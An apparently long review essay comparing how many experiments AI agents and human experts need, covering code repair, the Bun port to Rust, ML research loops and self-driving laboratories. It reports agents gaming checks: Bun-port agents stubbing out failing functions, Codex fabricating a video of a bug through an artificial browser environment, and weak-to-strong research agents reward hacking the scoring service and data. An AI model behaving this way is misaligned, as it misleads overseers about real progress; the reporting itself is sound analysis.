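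*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) describes an even more wasteful run, in which an agent tried 183 times to replace text in the same file, failing every time, until it reached its cost limit. Agents in the study also made edits, saw tests fail and restored the original code. Such waste was common even in successful runs, though less so than in failed ones.

An agent can also follow a sensible procedure but act on a mistaken belief. Wang, Huang and colleagues (*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, 2026) examined the written reasoning of four open-weight models in 400 attempts at harder problems. They extracted about 191 checkable claims per attempt and found that at least 9.6 per cent were false. The models were wrong more often about how the existing code worked (13.5 per cent) than about what the task required (5.5 per cent). In one case, a model claimed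 that the program already handled every email field in a numbered series, when it handled only the first two.

Most false claims did no harm, and 96.7 per cent of the successful attempts contained at least one. But Wang and colleagues traced 127 of the 188 incorrect fixes to a false claim. When they corrected such a claim just before the agent submitted its work, the agent repaired the related defect 89 per cent of the time. Only about 12 per cent of these corrections solved the whole problem, because other defects remained or the tests didn't cover the repaired behaviour.

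It is less clear why a diagnosis helps. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) gave agents a chain of suspected causes. With these chains, one agent, RepairAgent, produced fixes that passed its tests two to three times as often, depending on the model. But about half of the chains the researchers inspected contained no cause near the fault. They conclude that the chains help in some way other than pointing to the cause.

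### Programmers' runs compared with agents' runs

*Edit-Run Behavior in Programming and Debugging* (Alaboudi, 2021) provides a rough human baseline. Over a combined 28 hours of work, 11 professional developers edited and ran a program seven times on average before fixing a defect. Each debugging cycle took about a minute.

This seven is not directly comparable with the agents' average of 4.8 test runs per solved problem, because the faults were different and the runs were counted differently. The figure for people includes each time they edited the program and ran it, while the figure for agents includes only runs of test files they had written themselves, not existing tests or other commands.

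No published study seems to give people and agents the same faults and count how many runs each uses, so nobody can calculate an acceleration factor for debugging. Studies that measure only how long the work takes can't supply those counts.

### Cheap tests and the port of Bun

A software test often takes seconds, can usually be repeated under the same conditions, and ends in a clear pass or fail. An agent can therefore waste many runs and still succeed. If the test for the missing cent takes five seconds, the editing agent's three extra runs take 15 seconds. Three extra reactions in a chemistry laboratory might take three hours and use up materials.

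Easy-to-run tests can help AI systems complete large projects, such as the translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many common mistakes in handling memory. The work took 11 days in May 2026, with up to 64 copies running at once, and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner, who created Bun and works at Anthropic, supervised the work and estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

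The copies first translated every file without running any of the code, none of which worked yet. The compiler then listed about 16,000 errors, which the harness divided among the copies. Once the program could start, they used Bun's existing test suite. The tests were in TypeScript, a language that Bun itself runs, so they worked equally well on the old and new versions. On Linux, the suite had more than 60,000 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million checks.

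Willison (2026), an outside commentator, says this test suite was crucial to the project. It gave the agents an exact definition of success and showed them which files to work on next. Two days after the first complete round of automated testing, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. All the tests passed on Linux a day and a half later. The project's test servers had tested 135 versions by the time everything passed on every platform, not counting the tests the agents ran on their own machine.

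The agents also took shortcuts. When Sumner asked them to make the code compile, they replaced some functions that had errors with empty ones. Sumner told the other copies of Claude that were reviewing each change to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem disappeared within hours.

The test suite still missed 19 new faults. One came from a necessary step written inside a check. In Zig, that step always ran, but Rust removes such checks from the version that users receive, so the published version failed even though the developers' own version worked. Another came from a temporary number left in the code, which lowered the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded that limit.

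The port is strong evidence that agents can do a year's engineering work in days when they have a good test suite. It isn't evidence of sample efficiency, because there is no count of the runs engineers would have needed. Much of the speedup came from dozens of copies working at once.

### Testing with agents in practice

Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, argues for getting more information from each test. A test that has passed a thousand times on the same code will almost certainly pass again, so another run conveys almost no information, whereas a new test might reveal a fault. Centaur, a small processor designer where Luu previously worked, ran tests around the clock on about a thousand machines. Most of the machines generated new tests at random instead of repeating old ones, and Centaur shipped fewer than one significant user-visible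 fault a year.

Fuzzing means testing software with random inputs. Luu finds that an agent can write a fuzzing program that uncovers real faults within minutes. But agents choose the inputs badly and miss basic cases that even a hurried person would include. They do better when a person tells them in some detail what to vary and how to combine the variations.

Luu also compared reasoning with experiment. When agents had to explain when a fault first appeared, they were wrong about half the time, even after several rounds of independent analysis. Making them check their explanations by running code removed most of the errors, and worked better than having agents check one another's reasoning. These are one programmer's estimates, but they suggest that the near-perfect accuracy in the study of short programs doesn't extend to large ones.

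### Where agents still struggle

Some faults appear only occasionally, for instance when two parts of a program happen to use the same data at the same moment. Suppose a fault occurs in one run out of 200. An agent that makes an edit and reruns the test once will see it pass 99.5 per cent of the time, even if the edit did nothing. To have only a 5 per cent chance of being fooled, it needs n successful runs, where

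0.995^n = 0.05

This gives n ≈ 598. The runs take about 50 minutes at five seconds each, but more than four days at ten minutes each. Bun's developers now use fuzzing to look for rare faults in the parts of the program that read files and code. By July 2026, fuzzing had run those parts 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed fixes.

Slow programs pose a different problem, because the result is a measurement instead of a pass or a fail. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,262 performance problems that agents had fixed. The most common cause was repeated computation (27 per cent), and the most common fix was caching, which means saving a result for reuse. Tests that check only for correct answers can't show whether such a change made the program faster.

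Luu had GPT-5.5 try to speed up the same piece of code 50 times at its highest effort setting. The code ran only 1 per cent faster on average, with a standard deviation of 7.5 percentage points. When the prompt included an instruction to write tersely, the average gain was 3 per cent. With that much variation, reliably detecting a 2-point difference would take about 220 attempts with each prompt. Luu expected a person working by hand to do much better than any of the models tested.

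Agents can also go wrong when they can't easily rerun the system. In mid-2025, Luu asked OpenAI's Codex to find which change had broken part of a user interface. Bisection would normally suit such a search, but this fault had no automatic test. Codex named several wrong changes, then produced a convincing video of the feature working before one change and failing after it. When Luu tried both versions by hand, the fault didn't appear as it had in the video. Codex had built an artificial browser environment to create the effect. Models have improved since, but an outage on a live service can still depend on traffic and data that nobody can recreate, and an agent may have only the logs to work from.

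A weak test suite is harder to notice, because a wrong fix can still pass. Wang and colleagues found defects that the tests for their problems had missed. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* reports a manual check of a sample of fixes, in which 45 were correct and another 5 passed the tests but missed part of what was requested. Asking an agent to write more tests may not help much. A compiler engineer told Luu that models write tests good enough to get a feature past a human reviewer, but are bad at devising the awkward cases that expose faults.

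Finally, an agent may remove a symptom but leave its cause. Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 problems that all 19 agents failed to solve, although they needed only small fixes. The best agents found the right file every time. In one problem, a charting program doubled a figure's resolution on certain screens and saved the doubled value, so the resolution doubled again each time someone saved and reopened the figure, from 200 to 400 to 800. The correct fix was three lines that made the program save the original value, but finding it required understanding how the screen and saving code interacted. Newer models may since have solved some of these problems.

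Luu had the same problem while using agents to build a program that plays the board game Azul. The program nearly always opened in the second column. Lowering the value it gave to that column would probably have stopped this, but its estimates of the other columns' value would still have been poor. Luu instead had it swap the columns around partway through some practice games, so that it learned what each column was worth in different positions. Its play improved generally, and it eventually became stronger than the best human players.

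## Improving machine-learning models by repeated trials

Luu improved the Azul program by changing how it trained and then checking how well it played. Machine-learning researchers likewise spend much of their time changing the code that trains a model, running it, and keeping the change if the model's score goes up.

Each training run is an experiment. It occupies one or more GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing in AI, for a few minutes to several weeks, so a wasted run uses far more computing time than it would in debugging. The result is a score instead of a pass or a fail. Because training starts from random values, the score varies slightly between runs of the same code, so a small increase after a change may be due to chance.

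### Three ways to use a result

Suppose a researcher tries a new optimiser, the part of the training code that adjusts the model after each batch of data. The new optimiser is better than the old one but works only with smaller adjustments. If the researcher keeps the old setting for adjustment size, the adjustments grow out of control after 300 batches and the final score is terrible.

Greedy search changes the best code found so far, runs it, and keeps the change only if the score improves, so it would discard the new optimiser. The only information it uses from each run is whether the score improved.

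Evolutionary search keeps a collection of programs and their scores. At each step it picks a few, usually good ones, has a language model alter or combine them, and scores the result. A program slightly worse than the best can stay in the collection, which helps when neither of two changes works without the other. Each run supplies a score and a possible parent for later programs. But the score doesn't show why a program failed, and a program that scores badly rarely becomes a parent.

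An agent can also read the training log, which records how the error and the size of the adjustments changed during the run. It would see that the adjustments began to grow at batch 300, then reduce them and try the new optimiser again. Wen, Qiu and colleagues use nearly the same example in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* to argue that evolutionary search may abandon a whole line of research after a failure that an agent could repair.

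Diagnosis uses extra runs, so it lowers the number of runs per improvement only if enough failures can be fixed. Suppose that ten of 100 ideas are good, but five of the ten fail at first because of a bad setting. Greedy search finds five improvements in 100 runs, or one per 20. If an agent reruns those five with a corrected setting, along with 15 bad ideas that failed in a similar way, it finds ten improvements in 120 runs, or one per 12.

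Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks. Every agent used the same model, GPT-5.4, and had 100 runs per attempt, so the differences came from how the agents chose what to try. The score on each task was

improvement = (final result − starting result) ÷ (best possible result − worst possible result)

with the final result measured on a held-out test. The greedy agent averaged 0.192. The best agent, AI Scientist v2, averaged 0.193 with a much more elaborate tree search, which keeps several lines of work open and extends the most promising one. An evolutionary agent, OpenEvolve, averaged 0.151.

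These averages hide large differences between tasks. Greedy search scored 0.575 on a privacy task, where evolutionary search scored 0.032, but only 0.003 on a task about learning from unlabelled images, where tree search scored 0.113. Zou and colleagues suggest that greedy search does well where many small changes help, and gets stuck where nearly all of them fail. Their agent, which starts greedily and branches out once progress stops, averaged 0.208. Its lead may not mean much, since *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) notes that the gaps between the leading agents on this benchmark are small compared with the variation between repeated runs.

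The comparison also provides little evidence about reading logs. To keep conditions equal, Zou and colleagues gave every agent the same code editor and supporting tools in place of its own, and reported every score in one short format.

### People and agents against the clock

METR, an American organisation that tests what AI systems can do, compared agents with human experts on this kind of work in 2024. *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's benchmark, RE-Bench, as seven open-ended research tasks that take up to eight hours each. One task is to make a piece of GPU code run faster, and another is to use small training runs to predict the best settings for a large one. METR had 61 experts make 71 attempts.

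Whether the AI agents or the human experts scored higher depended on how much time they had. With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours split across several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

METR also found that the agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. An agent that fell behind after eight hours had therefore probably tried many more solutions than the person who beat it. Its early lead could have come entirely from running more trials, while the experts learned more from each one. The agents used models from 2024, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, and today's models are far stronger, so the balance after eight hours has very likely changed. Even with newer models, though, the design has a weakness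 as a test of sample efficiency, because it gives agents and experts the same number of hours but lets the number of experiments vary.

### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, released a small system called autoresearch. A coding agent edits the program that trains a small language model, trains the model for exactly five minutes on one GPU, and measures how well it predicts new text. If the score improves, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the previous version.

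Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Together, they made a somewhat larger model train 11 per cent faster. Tobias Lütke, the head of the software company Shopify, tried the system on company data overnight and reported a 19 per cent gain after 37 experiments.

Karpathy's agent needed 35 runs for every change it kept. It rejected about 97 per cent of its attempts, so each keep-or-discard result provided only about 0.19 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit for a test that is equally likely to pass or fail. The agent can learn more than that because it also sees the size of each score and a list of earlier attempts. Some of the changes it kept probably improved the score only by luck. In one early run it accepted a new random seed, the number that sets the random starting values, but the same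 seed didn't help in a later run.

Critics told Karpathy that researchers had been automating this kind of search for years under the name AutoML. Karpathy replied that neural architecture search, one of the older methods, was useless by comparison. He said autoresearch uses a language model that can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up on the internet.

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this claim on Karpathy's task. The conventional algorithms could adjust only 14 settings, such as model depth and batch size, within ranges that the researchers chose by hand. One of these algorithms, TPE, is a form of Bayesian optimisation that estimates where good and bad results tend to lie. Each method had 24 hours of training time, in five-minute runs, and the researchers repeated the test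 three times. The score is the number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of new text, so lower is better. Karpathy's original code scored about 0.991.

| Method | Average runs | Average best score | Runs that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPE | 317 | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, editing the code | 302 | 0.9770 | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, editing the code | 324 | 0.9814 | 12% |
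| Qwen3.5-27B, choosing the 14 settings | 289 | 0.9904 | 1% |
| Random choice of the 14 settings | 568 | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Hybrid of an algorithm and Claude Opus 4.6 | 340 | 0.9739 | 17% |

Claude reached almost the same score as TPE with almost the same number of runs, so it showed no advantage in sample efficiency. Qwen, an open-weight model, did worse. The conventional algorithms matched the results of its code edits in about a quarter of the training time. When Qwen could only choose settings, it kept making tiny changes near the starting point and did worse than random choice.

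The hybrid was better than either approach alone. An algorithm proposed every run, and on about 30 per cent of them the language model was given the algorithm's internal estimates and could replace the proposal. In a version that used Qwen, the algorithm once proposed batches of 61 examples, and the model changed the size to 64, which GPUs handle more efficiently. The algorithm would have needed many runs to find this improvement, because it has no information about GPUs. The model contributed prior knowledge, and the algorithm kept better track of past results.

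The models in this test could not use tools or the internet, so they had fewer advantages than Karpathy's agent. They also date from early 2026. No people took part, and nobody knows how many five-minute runs a good engineer would need to reach 0.977.

### Packing 26 circles

Program search also works on mathematical problems. Several systems have tried to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Each system searches for a program that produces a good arrangement, and each program it runs counts as one experiment.

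| System | Sum of the radii | Programs tried |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result by people | about 2.634 | unknown |
| AlphaEvolve | about 2.635 | no figure for this problem |
| ShinkaEvolve | about 2.63598 | about 150 |
| EurekAgent | 2.635999 | no figure |

AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary search system that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, needs only thousands of programs from its language model, according to the company, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions. ShinkaEvolve, which the Japanese company Sakana AI released later that year, also uses evolutionary search but tries to avoid uninformative runs. It rejects a new program before testing it if the program is too similar to earlier ones. It also tracks which of several language models has been producing the best improvements and uses that one more often.

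*EurekAgent* (Xin, Siow and colleagues, 2026) gave general-purpose coding agents more freedom. In each round, one agent reads the results so far and proposes up to three ideas, and a separate agent develops each idea for up to two hours. The agents may choose their own methods and submit as many versions as they like to a hidden scoring program. The circle problem took at most five rounds and cost less than $11 in model use. This low cost doesn't show how many experiments the agents ran, because an agent can test many programs in one session.

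Some of the drop from thousands of programs to 150 is probably a gain in sample efficiency, but the later systems also had an advantage because their developers knew that a better arrangement existed. EurekAgent's proposing agent can also search the web for published solutions. And a single program may run an ordinary optimisation routine that tries thousands of arrangements, in which case the program count leaves out most of the search.

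EurekAgent also beat the previous AI record by a very small margin, 0.000013. The scoring program allows overlaps of up to a millionth, so adding half a millionth to the radius of each of the 26 circles in a packing with no overlaps would raise the sum of the radii by exactly 0.000013. The previous record was set under the same tolerance, so the comparison may be fair, but the improvement could come from using more of the tolerance instead of from a better arrangement.

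Xin and colleagues also entered EurekAgent in seven past data-science competitions, and its scores would have won medals in six. The medals depend only on how its final scores compare with those of human contestants, regardless of how many models each side trained.

### The automated weak-to-strong researcher

In a study Anthropic published in 2026, Wen and colleagues compared AI agents with people on an open problem in AI safety, which is how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study this problem with existing models by using a small, weak model in place of the human supervisor. The weak model labels training examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The aim is to get the stronger model as close as possible to the performance it would have reached with correct labels.

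The score is called the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (S − W) ÷ (C − W)

W is the weak model's accuracy, C is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and S is the strong model's accuracy after training with only the weak model's help. If W is 60 per cent and C is 80 per cent, S would be 64.6 per cent for a method with a PGR of 0.23 and 79.4 per cent for one with a PGR of 0.97.

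In the main experiment, two small models had to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Each training run took less than two hours. Two of the researchers first spent a week adjusting four methods from earlier papers. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel. They had the researchers' code for the earlier methods, a forum for sharing findings, and unlimited use of a scoring service.

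| | Two researchers | Nine agents |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 7 days | 5 days |
| Combined working time | about 112 hours, at eight hours a day | 800 hours |
| Task | adjust four existing methods | adjust them or invent new ones |
| Best PGR | 0.23 | 0.97 |
| Computing and model costs | no figure | about $18,000 |
| Training runs | no figure | no figure |

Some of the agents' methods were simple. One first trained the strong model on the half of the examples whose labels the weak model was most confident about, then on all of them, and had a PGR of 0.68. Another kept only examples that were consistent with the strong model's own representation of the data, for instance because similar examples had the same label, and reached 0.75. A much more complicated method reached 0.93. It searched the strong model's internals for signs of which reply was better, used them to decide which labels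 to trust, and combined 16 separately trained copies of the model.

#### Different directions for different agents

The agents did much better when each started with a different, loosely worded research direction. Without assigned directions, they soon settled on the same few approaches, such as having the strong model learn from its own predictions. They improved more slowly and ended with a lower score.

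Wen and colleagues measured this narrowing by sorting the agents' ideas into 11 families and calculating the entropy of the mix. The entropy is log_2 9, or about 3.2 bits, if nine agents work on nine different families, and zero if they all work on the same one. Crowding wastes experiments because nine agents testing versions of one idea learn less about the alternatives than nine agents testing different ideas. Adding agents can therefore lower sample efficiency even as it raises throughput, a problem that a person working alone doesn't have in the same form.

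In smaller development tests, agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps or choose from a long list of specific ideas that Claude had written beforehand. When they could organise their own work, they tended to check an idea's main assumption with a quick, small experiment and start a full training run only if the assumption held. Careful researchers save experiments in the same way, but Wen and colleagues didn't measure how many runs this saved.

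#### Results on other data and larger models

A method that works on one dataset may depend on that dataset's peculiarities. Wen and colleagues therefore applied two of the agents' methods to the new tasks of checking answers to mathematics problems and checking computer code. They allowed only the settings to be adjusted. The agents' best method worked on both tasks. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's initial judgments, which were much worse on code.

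Wen and colleagues also tried one of the stronger methods, which had a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. The best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the range of random variation. They suspect that their way of eliciting the larger model's judgments was too simple, but they didn't test richer alternatives. So far, the large gain has been shown only for small models and the kinds of data on which the agents developed their methods.

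#### Reward hacking

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some exploited accidental patterns in the data that revealed the answers, some exploited the scoring service, and others selected lucky runs. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked one, the agents found others. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

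Unlimited scoring also makes the figure of 0.97 less reliable. The agents never saw the labels for the test examples, but they received a score on those examples after every submission and could use it to choose their next step. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set more like validation data, which researchers use to guide a search. The best of many scores is also likely to be partly due to luck. The results on mathematics and code are therefore better evidence that the agents found something real, at least for their best method.

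### Fewer experiments or more of them

The agents clearly got further than the two researchers, but nobody can calculate an acceleration factor without counts of training runs. The agents may have passed a PGR of 0.23 after a handful of runs or after hundreds.

The agents probably ran many more experiments in total, because they worked about seven times as long as the researchers, assuming the researchers kept to eight-hour days. If the nine agents had only trained models, each doing one two-hour run at a time, they would have completed 400 runs in their combined 800 hours. The real number could be lower, because the agents also had to read and write code, or higher, because many runs were shorter. It also depends on what counts as a run, since one test of the method that combines 16 models requires training all 16.

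The researchers were also adjusting existing methods to provide a baseline, while the agents were free to invent new ones. If the existing methods could not score much above 0.23, further adjustments would have helped little, however skilfully the researchers chose them. Two people given a week to invent their own methods might have done much better.

The study is strong evidence that agents can make progress on a research problem with a clear score, at a cost of about $22 per agent-hour. It does not show whether they learned more from each experiment than people would have.

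Other studies show that agents often use their runs badly:

- In *ComputeWise* (2026), eight leading models put only 52 per cent of their GPU time into work that the answer required.
- In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents used about 10,000 runs to improve on a human record for training a small model by 2 per cent. They sometimes gave up on a new optimiser before adjusting its basic settings, which is the mistake in the example above. When every idea had to be new, they made no improvement at all.
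- In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents trained language models with up to 1,000 GPU-hours each. Gemini 3.8 Flash used only 19 hours, yet people preferred its model to those of two agents that had used about 1,000. Across all ten agents, more computing did not go with better ratings.

Agents can save runs by thinking more before starting one. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), by researchers at Meta and two British universities, describes a language model that reads an agent's proposed experiments and predicts which is most promising. With this model's help, the agent took about 15 hours to match what it had achieved alone in 24 hours, an acceleration factor of about 1.6 in computing hours rather than runs. One version made its predictions without running any experiments, so its advantage came from its existing knowledge and the results it was given. The baseline was the same agent without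 help, not a human expert, who may already be good at rejecting weak ideas.

### Giving both sides the same budget

A direct test of sample efficiency would limit agents and people to the same number of training runs. RE-Bench gave them equal time rather than equal runs, and Wen and colleagues equalised neither. The studies by Zou and Ferreira controlled the budget carefully but included no people.

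*TasteVal* (2026) addresses the question more directly, because it compares how AI systems and human experts choose experiments. One model, the Researcher, decides which experiments to run and interprets the results. A separate coding agent writes the code and runs the experiments, so the Researcher's programming speed matters less. The Researcher has 40 hours of computing on a single GPU and can check at any time how much is left.

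This budget limits computing time instead of the number of runs. Forty GPU-hours would allow 480 five-minute runs or five eight-hour runs. This is arguably the better limit for machine learning, because researchers can fit in more experiments by testing ideas on small models first. Under a limit on the number of runs, a five-minute check would count as much as a full day of training.

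## Experiments in the laboratory

Chemists and biologists can also test ideas cheaply on a small scale, but a small reaction doesn't always behave like a large one, and more computing power won't make a reaction finish sooner. Robots can raise throughput by doing the handling. Most of the evidence on whether software can also reduce the number of experiments needed comes from self-driving laboratories.

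### How a self-driving laboratory works

In one large project, OpenAI's model GPT-5 designed experiments for an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe it in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. The aim was to make a protein more cheaply by cell-free synthesis. In this process, biologists take the contents of broken-open bacteria, which they call lysate, and add DNA that encodes the protein and chemicals that supply energy and building blocks. The laboratory repeats this cycle:

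1. GPT-5 designs a plate, which is a plastic tray with 384 small wells. A full plate tests 78 recipes in four wells each, and the remaining wells hold controls and samples for calibration.
2. A program checks that the laboratory can carry out the design, for example that the ingredients are in stock and the volumes are allowed.
3. Robots dispense the ingredients and carry the plate from one instrument to the next. Most plates then stay at 30 degrees Celsius for 20 hours.
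4. An instrument measures how brightly each well glows. The test protein is fluorescent, so the brightness shows how much of it the recipe made.
5. Software returns the results to GPT-5, which writes its interpretation in a notebook and designs more plates.

Most self-driving laboratories use Bayesian optimisation for the choices that GPT-5 makes here. People still decide what the software may vary and what it should improve.

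### Acceleration factors in published benchmarks

Adesiji and colleagues found 111 papers on self-driving laboratories, but only about 40 per cent of them compared the laboratory's performance with anything else. From the benchmarks they reviewed, they collected 33 acceleration factors, which ranged from 1.3 to 100 with a median of 6. Very few had a human baseline:

| Baseline | Number of factors |
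|---|---|
| Random choice | 19 |
| Conditions spread evenly over the range | 6 |
| Another algorithm | 6 |
| People | 2 |

Adesiji and colleagues describe the sixfold gain as an advantage over random sampling, but their median also includes comparisons with the other baselines. The median for the 19 comparisons with random sampling alone is 5. Only seven of the 33 factors came from running two separate series of real experiments. Another 19 came from replaying old data, where "running" an experiment means looking up its recorded result, and the remaining seven came from computer models.

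The factors tended to be higher in searches with more variables, with a median of 2.5 for up to three variables and 8 for four or more. Extra variables make random search much harder because a random recipe has to be right in all of them at once. They usually add less difficulty for an algorithm, which can use earlier results to move towards better conditions. But an expert wouldn't search at random either, so a high factor in a search with many variables doesn't imply a similar advantage over people.

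Some of the highest factors also depend on how the researchers counted. The factor of 100 comes from a simulation in which an algorithm took 100 steps to reach a result that random choice took 10,000 steps to reach. A study of tough mechanical structures found a factor of 18 when the target was the best result from an evenly spaced grid, and 56 when the target was the algorithm's own best result.

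A laboratory called Smart Dope, which makes light-emitting nanocrystals, has a reported factor of 37.5. It first ran 150 experiments spread over the range of conditions and used the results to train its algorithm. The algorithm then beat the best of those results within four more experiments, and 150 ÷ 4 is 37.5. If the 150 training experiments also count, the algorithm needed 154 and the factor is just below 1.

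Two of the factors involve people. One compares them with random search rather than a learning algorithm. The other comes from a simulated search for the best temperature for making a material, in which human experts needed 13 or 14 trials and Bayesian optimisation needed ten once its settings suited the problem.

Shields and colleagues compared 50 expert chemists with a Bayesian optimisation program at finding the conditions that gave the highest yield in a reaction, using results that an automated laboratory had already collected. Over the first five experiments, the chemists' yields were 15 per cent higher on average, but by the 15th experiment the program had overtaken them. Within 50 experiments, the program found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did.

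In that study, the program's acceleration factor would be below 1 for an easy target and above 1 for a difficult one. The chemists' early lead probably came from knowing how similar reactions behave. A language model that has learned the chemical literature could have the same advantage, which is one reason to put such a model in charge of a laboratory.

### Nearly 30,000 recipes for one protein

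Smith and colleagues report that the laboratory tested 29,527 recipes in six rounds during the six-month project with GPT-5. The best recipe made the protein for $422 per gram, 40 per cent less than the best published recipe, by Olsen and colleagues (2025), which cost $698. The new recipe also produced 27 per cent more protein per litre.

| Round | Recipes tested | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,502 | GPT-5 used only its own knowledge; staff improved the stock solutions |
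| 1 | 1,656 | Results from round 0 |
| 2 | 3,586 | Extra ingredients, most of them suggested by GPT-5 |
| 3 | 3,211 | Better DNA and lysate, internet access, analysis software, more detailed results and the paper by Olsen and colleagues |
| 4 | 4,244 | No major change |
| 5 | 7,809 | Grading of GPT-5's reasoning against criteria written by experts |

The rounds add up to 28,008 recipes, about 1,500 fewer than the reported total.

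This was a useful improvement, but it can't be used to calculate an acceleration factor because the baseline is a finished recipe rather than another search. The project also had no comparison plates with randomly chosen recipes, so its results can't be used to measure how much GPT-5's choices helped. In the early rounds, a second language model graded the designs before the laboratory ran them, but the best recipes came from high-graded and low-graded designs alike.

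The number of recipes suggests high throughput rather than high sample efficiency. In the studies that Adesiji and colleagues reviewed, an algorithm's advantage over random choice usually peaked after 10 to 20 experiments per variable. The best recipes here draw on about 20 adjustable ingredients, so by that rule the peak would come after 200 to 400 experiments. The rule is only a rough guide because it comes from searches with at most ten variables, but the laboratory ran about a hundred times that many experiments.

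GPT-5 also had to choose the recipes in large batches, with nearly 5,000 on average in each of the six rounds, so most recipes could not benefit from the results of others in the same round. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says that iteration is the bottleneck in much of life science and that autonomous laboratories exist to remove it, which is mainly an argument for throughput.

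Part of the saving came from using less lysate and DNA, but the laboratory's standard procedure, not GPT-5, fixed those amounts for every well. Based on the published figures, the cost of a litre of the mixture fell from $1,676 to about $1,283, and roughly four fifths of that reduction came from these two ingredients. GPT-5 still had to find a mixture that worked well with less of them, and the higher yield accounts for about 40 per cent of the total saving per gram.

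The biggest improvement came in round 3, when GPT-5 received the paper describing the recipe it was trying to beat and staff improved the DNA and lysate. Because these changes happened at the same time, their separate effects are unknown. But even before it received the paper, GPT-5 had suggested in its notebook several ingredients that turned out to be important in the recipe of Olsen and colleagues, including ribose and cheaper building blocks for RNA.

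The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the results measurable but the limitations significant. One limitation is that GPT-5 optimised the recipe for a single protein. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the new recipes on 12 other proteins, it produced only six in large enough amounts to see on a standard laboratory gel.

### Three semiconductors at the first attempt

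A language model would save far more experiments if its first recipe worked. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (August 2026), Schmidgall and colleagues report three cases in which it did. They used an extended version of Co-Scientist, a Google system of cooperating agents built on the Gemini models. The task was to grow three semiconductors, molybdenum disulphide, molybdenum diselenide and tungsten disulphide, in sheets three atoms thick.

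Researchers usually grow such sheets by chemical vapour deposition. They heat the ingredients in a furnace until the vapours react and form a thin layer of crystals on a nearby surface. Co-Scientist adapted the recipes to the laboratory's constraints within minutes, and all three materials grew at the first attempt.

How impressive this is depends on how many attempts people would need, but there is no reliable figure because researchers rarely publish their failed growths. The process is sensitive to small details, so a recipe that works in one laboratory may need adjusting in another. *Are we facing a reproducibility crises in materials synthesis?* (2026), which reviews the growth of molybdenum disulphide, cites a paper that is entirely about the shape of the crucible that holds the ingredients.

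An expert who has a one-in-five chance of success with an unfamiliar furnace needs five attempts per material on average. Co-Scientist's acceleration factor would then be about 5, and the expert would succeed three times in a row less than 1 per cent of the time. But if the expert can start from a good published recipe and succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the factor is only 1.25, and three successes in a row would happen about half the time. Three successes are also weak evidence of Co-Scientist's reliability, because they are consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate as low as 37 per cent.

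These semiconductors are among the most studied materials of their kind, so Co-Scientist could draw on many published studies. MXenes, a family of layered materials normally made with hazardous chemicals, were harder. Schmidgall and colleagues wanted a safer way to make them, using a semi-automated furnace. According to the Japanese news site TechFeed, Co-Scientist needed 25 rounds of human feedback, some of which may not have included a furnace run. The process produced a layered material that resembled the target, but its atomic structure is still unconfirmed. TechFeed also reports that people led the materials work and that the system worked alone only on the computer science part of the study.

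In another part of the study, Co-Scientist predicted the results of experiments on engineered *E. coli* bacteria, which spread across a dish in different patterns depending on the concentration of a certain chemical. It worked from a small number of images, and its predictions for various concentrations matched measurements that nobody had yet published. A biologist who trusted such predictions could measure a few concentrations and skip the rest.

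### Choosing which drugs and proteins to test

In drug research, biologists often have far more candidates than they can test, so an AI can reduce the number of experiments by providing a better list of what to test. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the original version of Google's system for this kind of work. The system generates hypotheses, has its agents debate them, and develops the best ones further. Google DeepMind (2026) announced the study's publication in *Nature* on 19 May 2026.

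In one test, Co-Scientist wrote research proposals suggesting approved drugs that might also treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Google Cloud's *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs* (2026) says that expert oncologists reviewed the proposals and chose which drugs to test, and that experiments on cells confirmed the predictions.

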